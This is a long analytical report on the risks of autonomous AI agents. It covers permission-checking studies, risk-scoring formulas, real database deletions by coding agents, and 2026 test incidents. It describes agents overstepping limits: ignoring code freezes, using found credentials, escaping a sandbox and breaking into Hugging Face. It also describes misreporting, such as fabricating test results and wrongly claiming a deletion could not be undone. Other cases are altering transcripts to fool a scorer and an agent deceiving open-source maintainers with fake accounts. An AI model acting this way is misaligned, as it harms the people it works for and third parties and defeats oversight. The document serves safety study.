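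*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) also isolates automated review. The researchers recorded actions proposed by three coding agents, then had nine models judge the same 227 actions without running them. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose files it may delete. As the title indicates, the models judged better when the limits of the user's permission were explicit. Because the actions are fixed, the test can't show what an agent would try after a refusal.

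Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask for it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) re-ran 89 attacks on eight agents with automatic approval switched off, and two of the agents carried out protected operations without ever triggering the approval step.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) varied how much autonomy an agent had when writing messages on a participant's behalf. The agent either needed approval for every message, needed it only when a message seemed to contain sensitive information, or sent everything automatically. A study of harm would need a similar design, but this one measured participants' trust and privacy concerns instead.

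*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* reports that agents exceeded their authorisation in 13.9% of runs in which they consulted the user and 21.7% of runs in which they didn't. But the agents chose when to ask. Claude Sonnet 5 did so before finishing in 45.6% of its runs, the highest share, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest, at 8.3%. The models that ask more may also be more careful, so forcing the others to ask might not reduce their overreach by as much as the gap between those two overreach rates.

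The most direct experiments on non-determinism change the temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues did this with coding agents and found that one agent solved fewer tasks at temperature zero. In Zhao's experiment, making the task longer reduced accuracy on the first 24 steps by 14.0 points at temperature 1 and by 12.8 points at the model's recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6. Lower randomness did little to prevent the loss. Both studies measured correct answers, so they don't show whether temperature affects harm.

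None of these experiments compares read-only with write access. An agent without write access obviously can't delete a file, but an experiment could still measure how often agents misuse write access and how often read-only agents get around the restriction.

### Scores that add and scores that multiply

Companies that want to score an agent's risk have to combine its properties without this evidence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority and reversibility, and adds up the ratings. Its typical tool-using agent scores 25 out of 36, an average of 2.08 per dimension. The agent gets a 3 for system reach, because it can call outside services, and a 3 for the number of routes by which data can leave.

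A single rating of 3 puts an agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so the scheme isn't purely additive. This prevents low ratings from hiding a serious danger. It also means an unsupervised agent that only reads public web pages is in the same tier as one that runs a company's payments.

ARC and the multiplying formula can rank the same two agents differently. Liu and colleagues give 17 points to a decision-support system, which advises people and leaves the decision to them. They put it in the highest tier because some of these systems read regulated medical or financial data. A transaction agent, which can make purchases and payments, gets 15 points and is in the middle tier.

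The formula reverses this order. The advisory system takes no actions that could do lasting damage, so the formula gives it zero. Suppose the transaction agent takes 20 steps per task, gets 1% of steps wrong, makes payments in 5% of steps, and has reviewers who miss half the errors. It would then commit 50 harmful acts per 10,000 tasks.

Some of the disagreement comes from ARC's ratings rather than its arithmetic. ARC gives the transaction agent a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", although the agent can make payments. Full authority to execute transactions should earn a 3, which would move the agent to the highest tier. The formula has its own gap. It ignores leaks of medical records and doctors who follow bad advice, both of which a hospital choosing between these two agents would need to consider.

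The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) describes a scheme that does multiply:

system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

The Alliance points out that because the ratings are multiplied, even small improvements in the limits on autonomy or permissions can reduce the total considerably. Reducing autonomy from 4 to 2 halves the score, but if the ratings were added, it would take only 2 points off a total of up to 16. According to *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, each rating runs from 1 to 4 and a score of 25 or more counts as high. The Alliance's examples range from 1 for a low-risk content helper to 48 for an agent that can change access policies on a live system.

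But nothing shows that a rating of 4 means twice the risk of a 2. The ratings also can't go below 1, so an agent with the least possible permission still scores 64 if its other three ratings are 4. In the formula, by contrast, an agent with no way to do damage scores zero.

OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, calls the properties of agents "force multipliers" but adds them up. Version 0.8 of its AIVSS scoring system (March 2026) rates ten properties at 0, 0.5 or 1, including autonomy, tools and non-determinism. It uses their sum, *F*, to raise the ordinary severity score of a security flaw, *B*, which has a maximum of 10. Before any reduction for safeguards, the calculation is:

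score = B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × M

*M* reflects whether attackers have a working way to exploit the flaw, and is normally 0.97. In one of OWASP's examples, an insider plants false information in a company agent's database. The flaw has a severity of 5.8, and the agent's properties add up to 7.5, which raises the score to 8.9.

In this scheme, full autonomy adds about half a point to a flaw with a severity of 5, whether the agent can control a company's servers or only read files. OWASP warns that its scores rank flaws by severity and don't measure how much worse one is than another, so the half point has no exact meaning. But the ranking can still be wrong if autonomy matters much more for the agent that controls the servers.

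OWASP's is the only one of the three schemes that rates non-determinism, which it weights the same as autonomy. Two agents that make the same number of harmful errors would therefore get different scores if one varied more between runs. A range around each score would show that difference in variability better.

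## Accidents with agents in everyday use

Risk scores predict how dangerous an agent will be. Accidents give a rough check on those predictions because they can show what an agent had permission to do, what it did and what its owner lost. Five cases between July 2025 and October 2026 involved neither an attacker nor, unlike some other 2026 incidents, an agent entering another organisation's systems. In four, someone gave an agent ordinary work and lost data, while the fifth may not have involved an agent.

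### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and an agent writes it. He used Replit, a platform that supplies both the agent and the database. According to a press article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin worked with the agent for nine days on a front end (the part users see) for a database of business contacts. The agent could change the live data as well as write the code.

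Lemkin then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database anyway. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that the database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

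The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, with nothing in the harness to block a deletion. Fortune (2025) made it sound like a technical control by calling it a protective measure intended to prevent changes to live systems.

The agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he apparently believed it. But Replit recovered the data, and The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Lemkin therefore could not rely on the agent's messages to judge the damage.

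### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the task in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the live data.

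Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. He says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had access to the whole account and the steps for creating it did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach, whereas Crane wanted limits on what it can do there. A token for the live project, which he would presumably have needed to manage its web addresses, might still have allowed the deletion.

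Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately and also seemed to remove the backups. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

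Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports. PocketOS and its customers lost a weekend's work and some trust, but apparently no records. Many retellings describe a permanent loss because Crane's widely shared post predates the recovery.

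When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. It fits the other facts, but the model generated it afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the command. Replit's agent was just as definite when it said, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible.

### A live database in place of a scratch one

The evidence for the next case is much thinner. In July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer asked Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to repair the database schema (the structure of the tables) of a personal project. The developer had given the agent access to the live database.

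The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of a schema. The comparison requires a "shadow" database that Prisma can safely wipe. The agent supplied the address of the live database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 of its tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

In this case the developer had granted the agent access, so it did not have to search for it. The entry draws on the developer's Reddit post and two websites that retold the story. It dates the accident to 28 July, but one of the websites places it in early August. The missing details and conflicting dates do not make the account implausible, because the mechanism is specific and anyone who knows Prisma could reproduce it on a test database.

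### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 another Reddit user described losing 48,218 files to Claude Code in 103 seconds. The post is no longer on Reddit, so the details come from news reports such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026).

The user was developing software to analyse historical data on stock options. The agent had to copy some files, correct the copies and test them without touching the originals. The first ten of eleven such tasks went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows folders, each a link to a folder of live files elsewhere on the computer.

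*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent wrote and ran a script to clear out the environment before rebuilding it. The script did not recognise the links, so it followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

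The project used Git for version control, but the script had also deleted Git's saved copies and history, leaving little more than a list of file names. A copy on another computer would have survived, but none of the reports establishes whether the developer had one or recovered anything.

### The Swedish television series

On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the deletion destroyed many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but had no knowledge of an AI agent being involved.

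TV4 then investigated and concluded that the cause was human error, with no AI involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, also said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors can recut the series, but TV4 has moved the premiere from November to 2027.

On the present evidence, the reported deletion of the TV show's edit does not belong on a list of accidents with agents. TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, and neither side has produced a log, but a named executive describing an investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that no report explains what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server.

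### Which safeguards would have helped?

| Accident | Would an approval step have stopped it? | Would narrower or reversible tools have helped? | Any sign that another run would have gone differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably, if the harness had enforced it | Yes. A separate test database would have protected the live one, and a rollback was available | A slight one. The agent had ignored earlier freezes without deleting the database |
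| PocketOS | Perhaps. The command showed a deletion but not that the volume was live | Yes. A 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo | None |
| Opus 5 and Prisma | Doubtful. The command looked like a comparison | Yes. The agent could have worked on a copy | None |
| 48,218 files | Doubtful. The error was in how a script handled links | Yes. A sandbox could have blocked changes outside the test folder | None. Ten earlier tasks went well, but they were different tasks |
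| Television series | Unknown | A working backup would have saved the edit, whoever deleted it | Not applicable if no agent was involved |

Whether a user would have approved these actions depends on what the user would have seen. The PocketOS command contained the word "volumeDelete" followed by the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits. An attentive user would have wondered why a routine task required deleting anything, but a user who also believed that the volume belonged to staging might have approved it. In the Prisma case, the only sign of danger was that a correct address appeared in the wrong place.

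Approval also looks more effective in hindsight than it is, because anyone reading about an accident already knows which command was dangerous. The users would have seen that command among many harmless ones. Anthropic's paid testers saw a dangerous command in the same way, and most of them approved it.

It is also hard to tell how much autonomy the agents had. Crane describes Cursor's advertised safeguards in detail but does not say whether he had set it to require approval before running commands. The missing safeguard could have been careful review, if he approved the deletion without reading it, or the approval step, if Cursor never requested approval.

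Narrower or reversible tools would probably have helped in all four accidents that involved an agent, and this conclusion depends less on guesses about human attention. But some restrictions would have hindered the work. For example, an agent with read-only access cannot repair a schema, although it can repair a copy and let the developer apply the changes.

The last column is nearly empty because owners seldom rerun an accident. They want their data back, and the conditions have changed by then. Lemkin's case is the closest to an exception. In the post announcing the deletion, he complained that Replit's agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", so ignoring a freeze seems to have been normal for this agent, and only the consequences were unusual.

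In the September accident, variation might have entered when the model wrote the script. The faulty script would delete the same files every time it ran on the same folders, but it is unknown how often the model would write a script with that fault. A researcher could measure this by filling a computer with dummy files, setting up the same links and running the task a hundred times. The developer's ten successful tasks cannot replace this experiment, because even if they had been identical to the eleventh, ten successful runs would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

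### Ordinary failures of access control and backup

The main rival explanation is that these accidents have little to do with AI and happen because someone gave a program too much access and kept no separate copy of the data, a combination that has led to disasters for decades. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that they "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Madden's post promotes a new version of Prisma, so blaming older tools has a commercial purpose, but independent evidence also supports the argument.

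Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer asked for help on the company's forum after losing a volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, a staff member replied that a deletion requested through the API was immediate and permanent. The customer had lost data through the same weakness that later affected PocketOS, though the thread does not show whether an agent, a person or an ordinary script requested the deletion.

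Much larger deletions have happened without any mention of an agent. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), copies in other Google regions did not help, and the fund would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud if it had not kept a backup with another company. If TV4 is right, its lost series is a smaller example of human error combined with a failed backup.

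The comparison with human staff also holds for mistakes of understanding. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Code destroyed engineer Alexey Grigorev's database, including 2.5 years of records, while he was using it to update a new website. Ferreira blames the permissions given to the agent, and argues that a junior administrator would not have understood the significance of the second website either.

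Agents generally act faster than people, which leaves less time for second thoughts between a mistaken idea and the command. But this explains little about how fast the damage happened once the command ran. A person who sent Railway the same request would have lost the volume just as quickly, and the faulty clean-up script would still have deleted about 470 live files a second if a person had written it.

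Agents give old weaknesses more chances to do harm. Suppose that twice a week an employee runs a command that could destroy live data, and gets one in 10,000 wrong. That employee would cause an accident about once a century. An agent with the same error rate that runs 200 such commands a day would cause one about every 50 days. These numbers are invented, and a fair comparison would also count how much work each got done. But a company can have more accidents this way even if its agents are no more likely than its staff to get a given command wrong.

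Agents may also find weaknesses that people leave alone. Crane's token had sat harmlessly in a file until the agent went looking for credentials. An employee who met the same mismatch could have searched the files too, but would probably have asked a colleague first. Abdelwahab similarly writes that an agent's actions follow less closely from what it was asked to do than a person's would.

Abdelwahab also claims that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and make things worse. The accidents only partly support this. Claude Code reported the September deletion straight away and told the developer to stop, but Replit's agent gave false information that could have discouraged Lemkin from trying a rollback. Railway also sells hosting to people who use agents, and has reason to blame an accident on odd agent behaviour in an otherwise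 sensible system.

The two explanations mostly answer different questions. Access control and backups explain well why one mistaken command could destroy so much, but not why the agent issued it. In the earlier formula, they account for *h*, the chance that an error leads to harm, and *x*, the size of the damage, but not for *c*, the chance of the error. A token with more permissions than it needs is also an example of tool use amplifying risk, so this explanation supports part of the amplification argument. It counts more strongly against the idea that these accidents required an unusually autonomous or erratic AI.

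Finding out whether agents cause more deletions than staff do would require counting each group's deletions in comparable work. Railway could not easily supply those counts because its systems treated the agent's request like one from a person or an automated pipeline. Prisma now tries to detect agents and refuses their most destructive commands until a person consents. A company that recorded both these refusals and the commands people run could start to make the comparison.

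### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI of all kinds, and it numbered the Replit accident 1152 and the Prisma accident 1676. It therefore added roughly 500 entries between the two, for events about a year apart. It is tempting to treat such growth as a measure of danger, but three quantities determine how many accidents a public list contains:

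reported accidents = runs × accidents per run × share that gets reported

Suppose a tracker lists 20 deletions by agents one year and 60 the next. If people ran agents three times as often in the second year, the accident rate stayed the same, and if they ran them five times as often, it fell by 40%. It fell further if journalists also became more interested and covered a larger share of the deletions. No public source gives the total number of agent runs, but the rapid spread of coding agents on GitHub that Anthropic reports would alone produce a steep rise in accidents.

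The share of accidents that gets reported is at least as uncertain. In April 2026, the same kind of request deleted volumes belonging to two Railway customers. The founder of one, PocketOS, wrote a long, angry post that quoted the agent's "confession", and news outlets around the world covered it. The other customer got a short reply on a support forum. Accidents in which an agent writes "I broke something" make better stories than commands that fail silently, so public lists probably overrepresent them.

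Because of publicity, a list of accidents can also include events that do not belong on it. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the Swedish claim as disputed on the day it appeared. Two days later, after TV4 had blamed human error, Utley's *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* (2026) still attributed the deletion to AI in its headline. A count of headlines would have included several reports of an accident that may never have happened.

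The AI Incident Database groups an event with an earlier one if the cause, the harm and the AI system are the same. This is sensible for a catalogue of ways in which AI can fail, but a hundred nearly identical deletions could appear as one incident, so the number of entries is closer to the number of kinds of failure than to the number of failures.

The accuracy of incident records also varies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups, although Railway recovered the data from a backup. The monitor warns that its entries are not the OECD's official views. A researcher who used them to estimate the damage from accidents would still have to check each one against later reports.

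Lists of incidents from security companies also need checking, because the companies sell protection against the events they list. Docker, whose software can isolate agents from the rest of a computer, describes a deletion from November 2025 in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named "~". When it tried to remove the folder, the computer read that symbol as the user's home directory. Docker gives the number of the public bug report, so others can check the story. It also describes an agent that deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop, and puts the loss at between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Survey answers about whether a company has had an "AI agent incident" are even harder to check, because the term could cover anything from a deleted database to a badly worded email.

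Reports of individual accidents can be useful even without a reliable count. Willison (2025) quotes a case from December 2025 in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The command was meant to remove three folders, but it ended with the symbol for the home directory, which was also involved in the November accident. The results were similar, although the mistakes were different. A rule against one faulty command would have missed the other, whereas a sandbox without access to the home directory would have stopped both. Two well-documented cases are enough to establish this, and knowing the total number of accidents would add little.

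Public lists omit most near misses. Outsiders know about the automated check that saved Anthropic's training jobs only because Anthropic chose to describe it. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to requests from programs, so if an agent repeated the PocketOS mistake, the customer could undo it within minutes and tell nobody. Public accident counts would then fall even if agents made as many mistakes as before.

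Companies that run such safeguards could publish how many deletions the safeguards block or reverse per million commands. Unlike accident lists, this rate would take into account the total number of commands and would not depend on press coverage. It would still miss any harmful command that the safeguard failed to detect.

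## Agents that acted on outside systems without authorisation

Sometimes a safeguard detects a problem and the people who see the alert let the work continue. On 27 June 2026, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to agents taking a test of hacking skills and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets.

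The accidents in the previous section mostly hurt the people the agents were working for. The agents in this section acted on the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test. Nobody had told the agents to do this, whereas people chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign. All the incidents below happened in tests or training, not in ordinary use.

### A test of hacking skills

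OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, the agent receives software with a specified flaw and has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in.

OpenAI runs the test to find out what a model can do before deciding what safeguards the model needs. It therefore switched off the classifiers, the automated filters that normally stop its models from helping with dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the instructions that OpenAI gives its models in products, and the automatic reviewer that checks their riskier commands. Switching off the filters is defensible, since they would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure, but it made the sandbox the main protection.

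Two models took part in the attack. One was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with its safeguards on. An outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents to the research model and 5% to Sol.

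The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could use an internal service that fetched software packages and could reach the internet. Agents found flaws in this service that OpenAI had not known about and used them to get out of the sandbox.

### Two months of earlier signs

The agents had been misusing the package service since the spring. On 8 May, during training, an agent needed files on Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package service to reach them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing scientific file left a note on the service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

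By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. A month later, agents gained administrator access. The 27 June alert followed, and on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then took it offline, removed the shared password and blocked the flaws it had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet again and started a new message board.

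OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board. Its engineers treated the July crash as a security fault and repaired it. This was reasonable but incomplete, because the agents still had tasks they could not complete and a shared service they could search for workarounds.

### What the agents reached

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private information and then run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

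The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Along the way, they broke into a computing environment that another company's customer had rented and used someone's account at a third company to store files.

skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside its systems. Over the whole four and a half days, the recorded actions average fewer than three a minute. Although many agents worked at once, the episode was slow compared with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

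Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. When its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI had switched off such safeguards for the attacking agents.

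At that point neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own research systems, some using material that earlier agents had left behind. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. The two companies compared findings on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

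### What the outside review found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. The transcripts included the models' chains of thought, the text a model generates while working towards its next step.

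OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack started, over 90% soon took part.

OpenAI and the reviewers disagree somewhat about the agents' aims. OpenAI's report describes them as cheating by looking for the answers online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. They already had a way to compute the flags, which they had discovered in less than four hours (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But they had read the paper introducing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI did not use such a scorer, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the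 flags. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore unnecessary even for getting a high score.

An AI classified the main motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts, though many expressed both motives. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

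The chains of thought show more clearly that some agents had information that the attack was off limits. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then gave two reasons to continue: its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The second reason resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of agents. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

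A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board whether it should email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and a third agent vetoed the email as social engineering. These agents were using a computer they had broken into at the time, so their restraint was inconsistent.

Agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people.

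The three reviewers had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could in principle have misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the reviewers write that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more dependable than the account of motives.

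### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and, by 25 July, had halted all use and training of the research model and the models derived from it. It also removed the package service from the test environment. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so a single flaw should not let them out.

It also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which had focused on coding agents used inside the company, to training and tests of its most advanced models. Serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

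This last rule most directly addresses what happened on 27 June, when the staff on call understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and staff might dismiss a real alert if the monitor also raises hundreds of false ones.

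### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms press figures that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The report also shows in how many runs nothing went wrong, which is rare for an incident and was missing from the accident lists in the previous section.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It asked seven models to break in and find a target, such as a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, as OpenAI had, but unlike OpenAI it had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes AISI's admission that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. In some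 runs, mistakes in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task.

The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the agent found a real open-source project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a review that supported the change and looked independent.

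A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. AISI found no resulting harm, but writes that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

The totals for each model follow from AISI's figures:

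| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The runs are a better unit than the actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

### Differences between models and between runs

These figures allow a rough answer to how much of the variation came from the choice of model. Score each run 1 if the agent took an unsanctioned action and 0 if it did not. The variance of the scores then splits into two parts:

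Total variance = variance between models + variance within models

0.075 ≈ 0.009 + 0.066

If the five models other than Mythos 5 are treated as one group, about 12% of the variance is between models and the rest is between runs of the same model. Knowing which model was running would therefore help only a little in predicting whether a particular run stayed within bounds. Even Mythos 5 did so in 34 of its 43 runs.

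The 12% figure understates how much the choice of model mattered. Mythos 5 overstepped at about seven times Sol's rate, but when an event is rare, most of the variance is within groups even if their rates are very different. If the two models had been equally likely to overstep and the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time.

The 88% includes any differences between the two ranges, and between runs with correct and faulty instructions, as well as non-determinism. AISI's summary gives totals for each model but not for each range or set of instructions, so readers cannot separate the effect of the task from variation between repeats.

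The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had. Treating all the runs as independent gives a plausible range of about 11% to 35% for the model's true rate under these conditions, but the real uncertainty is wider.

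A tester could still easily have missed the problem. At a rate of 21%, a single run has a 79% chance of being clean, meaning it contains no unsanctioned action, and five runs in a row have a 31% chance. A tester would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action. The other five models had 44 clean runs in total, which do not rule out a rate of nearly 7% across the group, and the rate for any one model could be higher.

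The total number of agents in the OpenAI incident is much less precise. The 700 that joined the attack were 3.5% of the total if "tens of thousands" means 20,000, and less than 1% if it means 90,000. These percentages are not estimates of how often an agent working alone would attack another company, because nearly all of the 700 joined an attack that others had started.

### Misconfigured tests or the models' conduct?

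Some incidents are little more than faulty tests. On the day AISI published its report, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a separate test. According to *Inside AISIs AI Cyber Evaluation Incident* (Blake, 2026), the test was misconfigured and the website had the same name as the fictional target. An agent told to attack a target by name has little reason to treat the real site with that name as forbidden.

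Several commentators view the larger incidents similarly. Willison finds AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" because the setup combined hacking tasks, open internet access and disabled filters. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the Hugging Face incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and objects to accounts that describe the agents as "giddy with excitement". ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, calls the same incident reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and points out that OpenAI had set the goal. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, wants to distinguish what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

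There is good evidence that the set-up mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and the test's creators believe that many of these are impossible. The 198 make up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules.

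OpenAI's follow-up experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the set-up and measured the result. In preliminary tests, giving agents the instructions and harness from its Codex product could cut their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. OpenAI changed the instructions and harness together, so the experiment does not show which helped. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that agents are safer in its products than in its tests.

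By contrast, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot". In a related argument about its own case, AISI says that its agent had no instruction to deceive anyone and that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

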